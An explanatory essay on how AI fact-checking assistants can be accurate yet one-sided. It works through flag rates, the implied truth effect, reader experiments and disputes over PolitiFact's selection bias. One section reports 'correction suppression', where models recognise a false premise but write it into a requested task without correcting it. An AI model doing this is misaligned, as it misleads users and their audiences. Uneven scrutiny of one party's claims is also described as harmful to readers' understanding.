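# Auditing which false claims AI fact-checking assistants choose to correct

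## How accurate corrections can still be one-sided

An AI fact-checking assistant is an AI system that tells people a claim is false. Some assistants do this when a user asks, some scan social media posts for errors, and others are general chatbots that come across a false claim while helping with something else. A *flag* is anything that marks a claim as false or misleading, such as a note under a post or a single sentence in a chat answer.

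Researchers have mostly studied whether these systems' verdicts are right. That is a separate question from which false claims get a verdict at all. An assistant could be correct every time it flags a claim and still flag one party's falsehoods far more often, or more harshly, than the other's. People who relied on it would then get a distorted idea of who says false things. News organizations have long had the same problem. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for tracking news coverage, cites experimental evidence that a writer can easily mislead readers without making an explicitly false statement.

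### Three kinds of assistant

Grok, the assistant on the social network X, answers when a user who doubts a post replies to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?" The answer is public and typically appears within seconds (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies inside existing threads. Only 17.8% of prompts asked for verification, and the rest included requests for general information, jokes and edited pictures. Even so, in *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, over eight months of 2025.

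AI note writers work without a reader asking them a question. They contribute to Community Notes, where X users write short corrections and X displays a correction only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while people still rate them, and X opened the system to automated accounts on those terms in 2025. According to X's developer documentation, such an account can search for eligible posts, have a draft evaluated and then submit it. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Purnell (2026) counted 24 active accounts that wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. AI note writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, whereas Grok can also tell a doubtful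 reader that a post is true.

A general chat assistant usually encounters false claims while doing other tasks. For example, a user might ask for a newsletter item on why burglaries in the city doubled last year, when they actually fell. The assistant can point out the error or just write the item. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls it *correction suppression* when a model corrects a false claim shown alone but complies when the same claim is part of a task. Outside researchers can collect Grok's public answers and Community Notes, but chatbot exchanges are normally private, so researchers can't see which false claims went uncorrected.

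### From claim to correction

A false claim can drop out of the fact-checking process at several points before any reader sees a correction. Li and Bakker (2026) give the clearest account of these points in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI note writer, ran it on X for three months, and published its code and prompts.

An assistant can correct only the claims that reach it. X offers a post to automated writers only after enough users have reported it as potentially misleading, so a falsehood that circulates among people who all believe it may never reach those writers. Fewer posts reach Grok, which answers in threads where somebody tags it. A chat assistant works from whatever the user types or pastes.

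A person or model must then choose the claim for checking. On X, users do most of this through their reports and their questions to Grok. Wack and Warren note that at times of high demand X now restricts Grok's answers to paying subscribers, which limits whose doubts lead to a check. Systems that scan text without human prompting need a model to judge which claims merit checking, a quality fact-checkers call *check-worthiness*. A chat assistant has to make a similar judgment about a request that may contain a dozen factual statements, most of them harmless.

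In the checking step, Li and Bakker's pipeline used one model, Grok-4-fast, to search the web and X for evidence, and passed the results to another, GPT-5-mini. For 6.9% of the posts it retrieved, the pipeline wrote nothing because the evidence was insufficient. Such a filter can affect political parties unevenly even if its design is neutral. If one party's false claims tend to concern published statistics and the other's tend to concern private conversations, the pipeline will more often find too little evidence to correct the second party.

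A fact-checking system may leave a post uncorrected even when it has found evidence. GPT-5-mini filtered out another 29.0% of the retrieved posts because it rated them as unlikely to be seen as misleading. Li and Bakker included this step to prevent spam notes on posts that are not misleading, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many false claims were also filtered out. Grok rarely declines to judge a post once a user has tagged it. It did so for 2.1% of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, but it gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%, which is a weak correction when the claim is plainly false.

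Wording can also stop a correction. Li and Bakker's drafts had to pass checks on their links and length, and on a score from X that helps catch opinionated phrasing. In drafts that pass, the wording determines how harsh the correction sounds and how much it explains.

Display is the last step in selecting corrections, and most notes proposed on Community Notes don't pass it. X displayed 13.07% of the notes from Li and Bakker's AI note writer. Purnell found that X displayed 18.0% of notes across all AI note writers, while 71.5% were still waiting for more ratings or were held back because their support came from one political side. Grok's replies appear immediately, though Bobek and colleagues found that they typically reach small audiences. Anyone who counts flags on X therefore has to say whether they counted all proposed notes or only those shown to readers.

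Wack and Warren took 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026 and looked up each one in the Community Notes records. They found no note on 84.4% of the posts and a displayed note on 3.3%. Many of the posts needed no correction, since Grok judged about half of those on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Still, the comparison suggests that only a small fraction of questioned posts receive a public correction, which leaves a lot of room for selection in which posts are corrected.

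### Sixty against twenty

In a hypothetical month, two parties, A and B, each make 100 false claims, and the two sets are equally serious. These 200 claims are the *claim pool*, all the false claims the assistant could have flagged. The assistant flags 60 of A's claims and 20 of B's, and every flag is correct.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the pool | 100 | 100 |
| Flags | 60 | 20 |
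| Correct flags | 60 | 20 |
| Precision (correct flags ÷ all flags) | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% |
| Flag rate (flagged false claims ÷ false claims in the pool) | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| False claims left alone | 40 | 80 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and the assistant's precision is 100% for both parties. The *flag rate* is the share of false claims, in a pool or in one group within it, that the assistant flags. It is three times as high for party A's false claims as for party B's.

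A reader who follows only the assistant's output sees 80 corrections, 60 of them against Party A, and would naturally but wrongly infer that A is three times as dishonest as B. Party B's 80 unflagged falsehoods may even seem more credible because other claims are flagged. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which labels on some false headlines made unlabeled headlines seem more accurate.

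A gap this wide can build up from smaller differences at several steps. To flag a claim, the system has to encounter it, select it, check it and then speak up. If 88% of A's claims pass each of these four steps and 67% of B's do, the system flags about 60% of A's claims (0.88⁴) and 20% of B's (0.67⁴). Someone inspecting only one step would find a difference of 21 percentage points, and might attribute it to the kinds of claims each party makes.

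### Why accuracy tests miss the gap

Suppose an evaluator has experts grade all 80 corrections, and the score is 80 out of 80. The score would have been the same if the assistant had flagged 20 of A's claims and 60 of B's, or 40 of each. More careful grading cannot reveal the difference, because the score leaves out the 120 claims that the assistant didn't flag.

Published scores for AI note writers don't measure which false posts the writers choose to correct. Purnell's "verdict success rate" divides the notes that raters approved by all the notes on which the rating system reached a verdict. The rate is 88.8% for AI writers (5,673 of 6,391 notes) and 68.5% for human writers. Purnell designed the measure to separate the quality of notes from the shortage of raters, and it does that, but it leaves out false posts on which nobody wrote a note. In one analysis, Li and Bakker compared AI and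 human notes on the same posts so that differences between posts would not distort the comparison. This is a sound way to judge how well a model writes notes, but it removes the choice of posts from the analysis altogether.

A benchmark of direct questions fails for a different reason. The evaluator does have the whole pool, and asks the assistant whether each of the 200 claims is true or false. An assistant with good factual knowledge may answer all 200 correctly, scoring 100% on both parties' claims. But because the evaluator presents each claim and requires an answer, the benchmark tests only the checking step. In ordinary use, the same assistant could still flag 60 of A's claims and 20 of B's.

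Chen and colleagues tested whether models that can recognize a false premise also correct it during an ordinary task. They wrote 300 false premises and gave each to eight models twice, once alone and once inside a task with a role, an output format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested commentary. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, corrected 96.3% of the premises shown alone and 10.0% of those inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%, respectively. The instruction against commentary makes this a demanding test, and some users would want a model to obey it. Chen and colleagues conclude that tests on isolated claims substantially overestimate reliability in use. Their benchmark groups premises by type of error and by subject, so it shows that models can fail to correct claims they know are false, but not whether this happens more often for one political side.

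### Selection bias and framing bias

Media scholars use *selection bias* to mean that someone's choice of items differs systematically in ways their stated standard does not explain. (In statistics, the same term means a flaw in how a sample is drawn.) *Framing bias* means that the facts are correct, but the presentation of the chosen items differs systematically in tone, emphasis, context or sources.

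An assistant that flags 60 of A's false claims and 20 of B's may be following its stated standard, even if the two sets of claims are equally serious. If it promises to flag the most widely shared falsehoods, the gap could arise because A's claims spread further. If it promises to answer whoever asks, the gap could arise because users asked about 60 of A's claims and 20 of B's, in which case the imbalance comes from users' questions. Unequal flag rates are evidence of selection bias only after the auditor has compared them with what an impartial selector would have picked.

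In *Media bias in presidential elections*, D'Alessio and Allen (2000) pooled 59 quantitative studies of American campaign coverage since 1948 and divided bias more finely, into three types. *Gatekeeping bias* is a preference for selecting stories from one party or the other. *Coverage bias* concerns the relative amount of coverage each party receives, which *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) illustrates with the length of newspaper articles and time on television. *Statement bias* concerns how favorable the coverage is. Studies that look for partisan bias don't always find much of it: D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers, virtually none in newsmagazines, and small coverage and statement biases on television network news that they thought probably insubstantial.

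The division applies fairly well to assistants. Gatekeeping bias corresponds to the gap between 60% and 20%, and is the plainest form of selection bias. Statement bias is a form of framing, and appears when the assistant calls A's error a lie but describes B's as a claim that lacks context. Coverage bias falls between selection and framing. If the assistant flags claims from both A and B, but writes three paragraphs with five links about each of A's and one line about each of B's, the difference is one of emphasis and belongs with framing. A count of all corrections per party mostly reflects selection.

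Selection matters more in fact-checking than in news coverage. A news story can help or hurt a party, so a newspaper that runs more stories about party A than party B has not necessarily favored either. But a correction is nearly always unwelcome to the person who made the false claim. An assistant that corrects party A's false claims more readily than party B's therefore puts party A at a disadvantage, even if it words every correction courteously.

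Selection is also the harder of the two to observe, in both newsrooms and software. Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, call it the least studied form of media bias, probably because researchers must account for events that an outlet did not report. In their data on Italian vaccine news, independent reliability ratings matched how outlets told their stories but were less accurate about which events they chose to cover. Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh media need a review?*, measured only statement bias in one news site's political reporting, partly because gatekeeping and coverage bias are difficult to measure with a single outlet. An audit of a single AI assistant has the same difficulty.

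People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what it means. Some think an assistant has done its job if its corrections are accurate. Others think unequal scrutiny is bias even when every correction is accurate. A third group, closer in approach to media researchers, thinks auditors can measure selection in assistants much as they do in news, and should settle particular cases that way. Much of the disagreement is about whether silence about a false claim can mislead, and whether a developer is responsible for an imbalance that began with users' questions. The rest is about who sets the benchmark for what an impartial selector would have flagged, and where a list of all the false claims could come from when everyone who compiles one has to choose what to include.

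## The view that accurate corrections are enough

On this view, an assistant that makes only accurate corrections has done its job, whichever party the corrections concern. Each correction gives readers a reason not to believe a false claim, whether or not the assistant corrects anyone else's claims. Martel and Rand showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans in an experiment that Glauser (2026) describes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels reduced sharing by more than 16%. Corrections also work outside experiments. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated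 that attaching a note cut the later growth in reposts by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones.

The person who made the false claim has no good complaint either, because nobody has a right to have a falsehood go uncorrected. If party A's supporters object that too few of party B's false claims were corrected, the assistant can correct more of them. Withdrawing accurate corrections of A would leave readers worse informed about A without telling them anything more about B.

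Corrections can be accurate even when their writers have partisan motives. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), a paper on the people who rate Community Notes, Allen, Martel and Rand found in 2022 that contributors to the program's early version mostly chose to check posts by their political opponents, but their notes were still accurate. Someone who only wants to know whether a post is true can use such a note whatever the writer's reason for choosing the post.

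### Unequal counts under a neutral rule

Counting the flags against each side is a bad test of balance, though the easiest, because one side may make more false claims than the other. Suppose party A makes 300 false claims in a month and party B makes 75, and the assistant flags 40% of each, or 120 for A and 30 for B. To bring B up to 120, the assistant would need 90 more flags, but only 45 of B's false claims remain unflagged, so it would have to flag at least 45 true claims. To bring A down to 30, it would have to drop 90 accurate corrections.

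In a 2024 *Nature* study, Mosleh and four colleagues found a difference in behavior of about this size on Twitter, now X. Mosleh (2024) describes the design in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences in platform enforcement*. The researchers randomly sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

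The researchers also looked at what these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news). Politically balanced groups of laypeople also rated the sites, since critics might suspect the fact-checkers of bias. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A rule that imposed the same penalty for every such link would therefore have penalized the Trump group about four times as often, even though the rule made no reference to politics. The association between conservatism and low-quality sharing also appeared in seven other datasets, which ran from 2016 to 2023 and included data from 16 countries.

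The paper concludes that under neutral policies "political asymmetries in enforcement should be expected" (quoted in Iyer, 2024, *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*). This is a strong reply to anyone who infers bias from totals alone, for example from the finding in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) that Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

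This argument is a weaker reply to a complaint about selection. Mosleh states that the analyses do not rule out bias by the platforms. Twitter could have judged Trump supporters more harshly on top of the difference in behavior, and no one could tell from the suspension totals alone. The ratings also apply to whole websites, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. Most importantly, unequal numbers of falsehoods can explain unequal counts, but they can't explain why an assistant would flag 60 of party A's false claims and 20 of party B's when each party made 100.

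### What a reader can infer from silence

Defenders of this view have to assume that an unflagged claim doesn't change what the reader believes. The main objection is that readers also learn from the absence of a flag. Suppose that 30% of each party's claims are false, and that the assistant flags 60% of Party A's false claims, 20% of Party B's, and no true claims.

| Per 1,000 claims | Party A | Party B |
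|---|---|---|
| False claims | 300 | 300 |
| False claims flagged | 180 | 60 |
| False claims unflagged | 120 | 240 |
| True claims, all unflagged | 700 | 700 |
| Unflagged claims in total | 820 | 940 |
| Chance that an unflagged claim is false | 120 ÷ 820 = 14.6% | 240 ÷ 940 = 25.5% |

In general, if a share *p* of claims is false and the assistant flags a share *f* of those, an unflagged claim is false with probability *p*(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *pf*). For both parties, this probability is below the initial 30%, but the drop is much larger for A. A reader who does not know the flag rates differ will trust both parties' unflagged claims equally. Across both parties, 360 of the 1,760 unflagged claims are false, or 20.5%. A reader who applies that figure to both will be about 6 percentage points too suspicious of A's unflagged claims and 5 points too trusting of B's, although every correction they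 read was accurate.

The relative gap can widen as assistants improve. If the flag rates rise to 95% for A and 75% for B, still 20 points apart, 2.1% of A's unflagged claims are false, compared with 9.7% of B's. B's unflagged claims are then more than four times as likely to be false as A's, and readers have better reason than before to rely on the assistant not flagging a claim.

Equal flag rates don't always solve this problem. If 40% of A's claims and 20% of B's are false, and the assistant flags 60% of each party's false claims, then 21.1% of A's unflagged claims are false, compared with 9.1% of B's. To make silence equally reliable, the assistant would have to flag 85% of A's false claims while still flagging 60% of B's. The objection from silence therefore goes beyond a demand for equal scrutiny, because readers can't interpret silence correctly without knowing how often the assistant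 misses each side's false claims.

### The implied truth effect

When some false headlines carry warnings, people find the headlines without warnings more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They first showed that a perfectly rational reader would react this way. Their model reader starts with beliefs about whether a headline is true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. Whatever those values are, a missing warning raises the reader's confidence in the headline, because checkers might have looked at it and found nothing wrong.

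They then ran an experiment on belief with 5,271 Americans, who rated 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the group without warnings gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. The group that saw warnings gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a warning and 0.229 to those without one. It also rated true headlines higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. The changes were small, but the implied truth effect was about a third the size of the warning effect.

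The effects were larger in an experiment on sharing, which had 1,568 participants and used a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. When there were no stamps, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Afterward, 38.3% said the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, although the instructions had explained that some were unchecked.

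Spillovers of this size could outweigh the benefit of the corrections. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings increase the average believability and spread of false news if checkers tag fewer than about a third of false headlines. Party A's flag rate of 60% would be above that threshold, and party B's rate of 20% would be below it. In the sharing figures, flagging a false claim lowers willingness to share it by 13.7 points, and leaving it unflagged raises willingness by 6.4. Average willingness to share would fall by 5.7 points for A's false claims (0.6 × 13.7 − 0.4 × 6.4) and rise by 2.4 points for B's (0.8 × 6.4 − 0.2 × 13.7), so B's would spread more than if there were no assistant.

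That calculation probably overstates the harm in ordinary use. Participants in the sharing experiment read that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, so a missing warning was stronger evidence than usual that a headline was true. Pennycook and colleagues accept that the effect may shrink when people believe most headlines go unchecked.

Later evidence is mixed. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Six posts were false, and two of the three groups saw four of these debunked in a short comment from another user. Ratings of the uncorrected posts, true or false, did not change significantly. The study therefore did not find the implied truth effect, but its conditions made the effect hard to find. The comments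 moved ratings of the corrected posts by at most 0.17 on a four-point scale, so a spillover a third as large would have been difficult to detect. Readers also have little reason to think that a user who comments on one post has checked all the others.

Labels that look systematic may work differently. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labeling AI-generated content, describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Measures against misinformation can also make people more doubtful in general. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checks and other such measures lowered the credibility of both factual and false information.

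On X, the absence of a Community Note is almost no evidence that a post is true. Among the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 7.0% of those it judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are right, 48.6% of all these posts were false, as were 47.2% of those without a displayed note. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) also supports this conclusion. A model scored posts from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were, and posts with displayed notes averaged 0.732, compared with 0.716 for posts whose notes were still waiting for enough agreement among raters. Because so few posts have displayed notes, the danger is mainly that readers will assume someone has checked the posts without them.

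### How readers respond to AI fact-checks

The experiments above used labels or comments that readers took to come from people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 on 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines. Half were true, and equal numbers favored each party. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see them, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers measured *discernment*, the percentage of true headlines that participants believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed.

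The average effect was smaller than the title suggests. Discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who always saw ChatGPT's checks, which was not statistically significant, and barely changed among those who could choose whether to see them. The checks did significant harm in particular cases. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

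In this study, ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as wrong. The study therefore did not test accurate corrections, and a defender of them can fairly say that it shows the damage done by inaccurate and indecisive ones. But the gain from human fact-checks came largely from confirming true headlines, which an assistant that only corrects falsehoods never does.

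A newer model did much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss headlines with two fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One used left-leaning news sources and a left-leaning persona, and the other used right-leaning ones. They correctly judged 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, depending on the bot and the experiment. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Correct verdicts lowered trust in false headlines by about 0.8 points and raised trust in true ones by about 1 point. The bot's perceived politics made no difference to how much trust in false headlines fell.

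Wrong verdicts also persuaded people, lowering their trust in true headlines by about 1 point. People seem to follow a capable AI fact-checker whether it is right or wrong, so its accuracy matters a great deal, as the defender of this view says. But the chatbots gave an answer on every headline, and so did ChatGPT for the participants who always saw its checks. These experiments therefore can't show what readers infer when an AI assistant says nothing.

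Other work suggests that an assistant's accurate corrections may benefit some readers more than others. In two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom, Shan, Thatcher and Wattal found that AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives; conservatives responded about equally to both (described in Leeds School of Business, *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives*). Defenders of this view also can't count on readers learning to catch the falsehoods that an assistant misses. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting skill at telling true news from false.

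### Would a "not checked" label help?

A defender can accept that silence misleads and propose a simple fix: telling readers which claims the assistant has not checked. This can work in principle. Suppose the assistant checks 600 of A's 1,000 claims and 200 of B's, picks them without regard to whether they look false, and marks every claim "false," "true" or "not checked." Since 30% of each party's claims are false, 30% of the unchecked claims are false for both parties. A reader who treats "not checked" the same way for A and B makes no mistake, even though the assistant checks A three times as often.

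The result depends on picking claims blindly, but fact-checkers look for claims that seem doubtful. In the extreme case, an assistant would check only claims that turn out to be false, and its "not checked" claims would be the same 820 and 940 as before, with the same 14.6% and 25.5% chance of being false. The label would stop readers from thinking that the assistant had approved those claims, but it would not show that B's were riskier.

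Pennycook and colleagues ran the nearest experimental test. A third group in their sharing experiment saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines as well as "FALSE" stamps on three-quarters of the false ones, so a headline with no stamp was plainly unchecked. The implied truth effect disappeared. Participants would consider sharing 26.9% of unstamped false headlines, slightly below the 29.8% in the group without stamps, and the share who thought unstamped headlines had been verified dropped from 38.3% to 16.0%. But removing the ambiguity also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

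It is less clear that "not checked" would have the same effect without "true" verdicts beside it. Readers don't reliably treat a missing verdict as neutral. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's "unsure" answers made false headlines more believable. In the GPT-5.1 experiments, an "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points, but for true headlines it lowered trust by 0.63 points in one experiment and raised it by 0.19 in the other. Readers may or may not notice the difference between "Unverifiable", which suggests that someone looked and found too little, and "not checked", which means that nobody looked.

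Few fact-checkers offer the combination that worked. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organizations were "true." X's rules prevent Community Notes from displaying notes that confirm a post, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading. Grok confirms claims, but it doesn't mark the posts that nobody asked about. The combination would be most awkward for a chat assistant, which, when asked to write a newsletter item, would have to mark each statement it had not checked in text that the user wants to publish.

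## The view that unequal scrutiny is itself bias

Some critics think a fact-checker who goes after one party's weakest statements and leaves the other party's alone is biased, even if every verdict is right. Labels that tell readers which claims nobody checked would not satisfy these critics, because they object to the choice of claims. They developed this argument against human fact-checkers, mainly PolitiFact, an American organization that rates politicians' statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire." It applies to AI assistants with little change, because an assistant also picks a few claims out of a very large number.

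Two political scientists, Uscinski and Butler (2013), make the academic version of this argument in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. Much of the paper is about how checkers reach verdicts. They object to rating predictions, which nobody can yet verify, and to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts. They also argue, according to the summary in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021), that checkers who pick cases without a system can give a false impression of how honest a politician is overall. Suppose a senator makes 1,000 checkable statements, of which 100 are false. A checker who picks 20 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones, and rates all 40 correctly, will publish a record in which 50% of the senator's statements are false, when the real figure is 10%.

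Critics of PolitiFact take much of their material from its founding editor, Bill Adair. In a 2009 interview quoted by Smart Politics (2011), he said that PolitiFact checks "things we are curious about," and that it checks a statement if the staff think the speaker is wrong. He also compared a politician's collected ratings to the statistics on the back of a baseball card. Unlike a batting average, which counts every at-bat, those ratings cover only the statements PolitiFact picked, many of them because they looked wrong. Adair later told critics, "We are journalists, not social scientists," in a reply quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review.

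Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, answered that fact-checking exists to inform people about particular claims, not to establish who lies most. That is a good defense of any single check, but it doesn't help much with a scorecard, which people will use to compare politicians whatever its makers intend. When a chart ranking politicians by their ratings circulated in December 2015 under the headline "All Politicians Lie. Some Lie More Than Others," a writer for the Washington Examiner objected that the figures described only the claims fact-checkers had decided to check.

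### Counting the verdicts

Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota made the best-known count, for Smart Politics. He took 511 statements that PolitiFact rated between January 2010 and January 2011 and kept the 379 by current and former officeholders. PolitiFact had rated almost as many Democratic statements (179) as Republican ones (191). It rated 39% of the Republican statements "False" or "Pants on Fire," compared with 12% of the Democratic ones.

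Others have repeated the exercise. LegBranch's *Are Members of Congress "Truthful?"* (2013) reports that the Center for Media and Public Affairs at George Mason University found a similar gap in early 2013. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, publishes running tallies on its blog, including NewsBusters' *Zero Lies!* (2026). It counts only ratings of elected or appointed officials. Graham's *Alert The Media! PolitiFact Located a Lying Democrat* (2026), a newspaper column by one of the group's directors, updates the figures.

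| Tally | Period | Ratings counted as false | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostermeier | Jan. 2010 – Jan. 2011 | Bottom two | 74 of 191 (39%) | 22 of 179 (12%) |
| Ostermeier's data, recounted | Jan. 2010 – Jan. 2011 | Bottom three | 101 of 191 (53%) | 44 of 179 (25%) |
| Center for Media and Public Affairs | Jan. – May 2013 | Bottom two | 32% | 11% |
| NewsBusters | Jan. – Mar. 2026 | Bottom three | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
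| Graham | Jan. – June 2026 | Bottom three | 71% | 31% |

For the period between July 31, 2024, and July 2, 2026, Graham counts only PolitiFact's harshest rating, "Pants on Fire." By that count, PolitiFact gave the rating to Republicans and conservatives more than 50 times, including 32 times to Donald Trump, and never to a Democrat.

The results depend heavily on which ratings are counted. The Media Research Center includes "Mostly False," which PolitiFact called "Barely True" at the time of Ostermeier's study. With that rating included, his three-to-one gap shrinks to about two to one. Ostermeier counted the bottom two ratings for officeholders but the bottom three for some 80 statements by commentators and groups outside elected office. Under the bottom-three count, conservatives did worse than liberals, by 50% to 41%. His table also gives the bottom-two figures for these statements, which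 show liberals doing slightly worse, by 31% to 29%.

The 2026 figures rest on few cases. If 24% of the Democratic statements PolitiFact picked were false, a run of 11 without a false verdict would still happen about one time in 20. Trump also accounts for much of the imbalance in attention. He was the subject of 17 of the 32 Republican checks in the first quarter, and without him the count is 15 Republican checks to 11 Democratic ones.

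Even a large and stable gap would not be enough to identify its cause. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the political scientist John Sides found nearly the same three-to-one ratio in 2009, in a few dozen verdicts on health care reform, and concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest. Ostermeier suspected that PolitiFact was responsible for the gap he found. His numbers are consistent with either explanation. If PolitiFact picked statements at random, about 39% of Republican statements and 12% of Democratic ones were false. Suppose instead that each party's officeholders made 1,000 checkable statements in the 13 months he studied, and that 25% were false on each side. Then PolitiFact flagged 74 of 250 Republican falsehoods (30%) and 22 of 250 Democratic ones (9%).

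MinnPost's *Politifact responds to U researcher's anti-GOP bias claim* (2011) pointed out that to prove selection bias, a critic would have to show that PolitiFact pursues Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones. The Media Research Center sometimes attempts this, as when its site NewsBusters complains that PolitiFact never rated Senator Elizabeth Warren's claim to Native American ancestry. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns a claim PolitiFact didn't rate, but an example that a critic chose can't show how often PolitiFact ignores such claims.

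Two other counts suggest that the choice of statements matters. In October 2012 the Center for Media and Public Affairs compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker had rated statements from that summer's presidential campaign. Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking* reports that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at almost twice the rate of Democratic ones, while the *Post*'s ratings were more balanced. The politicians were the same, so the difference must come from which statements each organization picked or how it graded them.

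In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at who a statement is about rather than who made it. Among 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023, the false ones were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These corrections therefore tended to protect Democrats from false statements. This could reflect what people were saying or what the two organizations chose to check.

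### What the complaint changed

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States, calling them "too politically biased." *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, 2025) interprets this as a complaint about which claims they chose to check. Meta now uses notes written by users there, much as X does, so users now choose which claims to correct. Renault and colleagues found that X's notes also flag Republicans more often, so anyone who objected to the fact-checkers only because they flagged one party more than the other should object to X's notes too.

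A related complaint entered federal purchasing policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order responded to disputes over how models handled race and sex, not to counts of fact-checks. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral, and it opposes partisan judgments that developers build in deliberately. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for putting these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

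An assistant that made only accurate corrections, most of them against one party, could meet the truthfulness requirement. The neutrality requirement is harder to apply, because the imbalance may be unintentional.

### How far fact-checkers pick the same claims

If newsworthiness determined which claims to check, organizations that cover the same politicians would mostly check the same statements. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues tested this on Trump's first term in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023). They searched the *Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims for the 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, and found 397 (77.4%).

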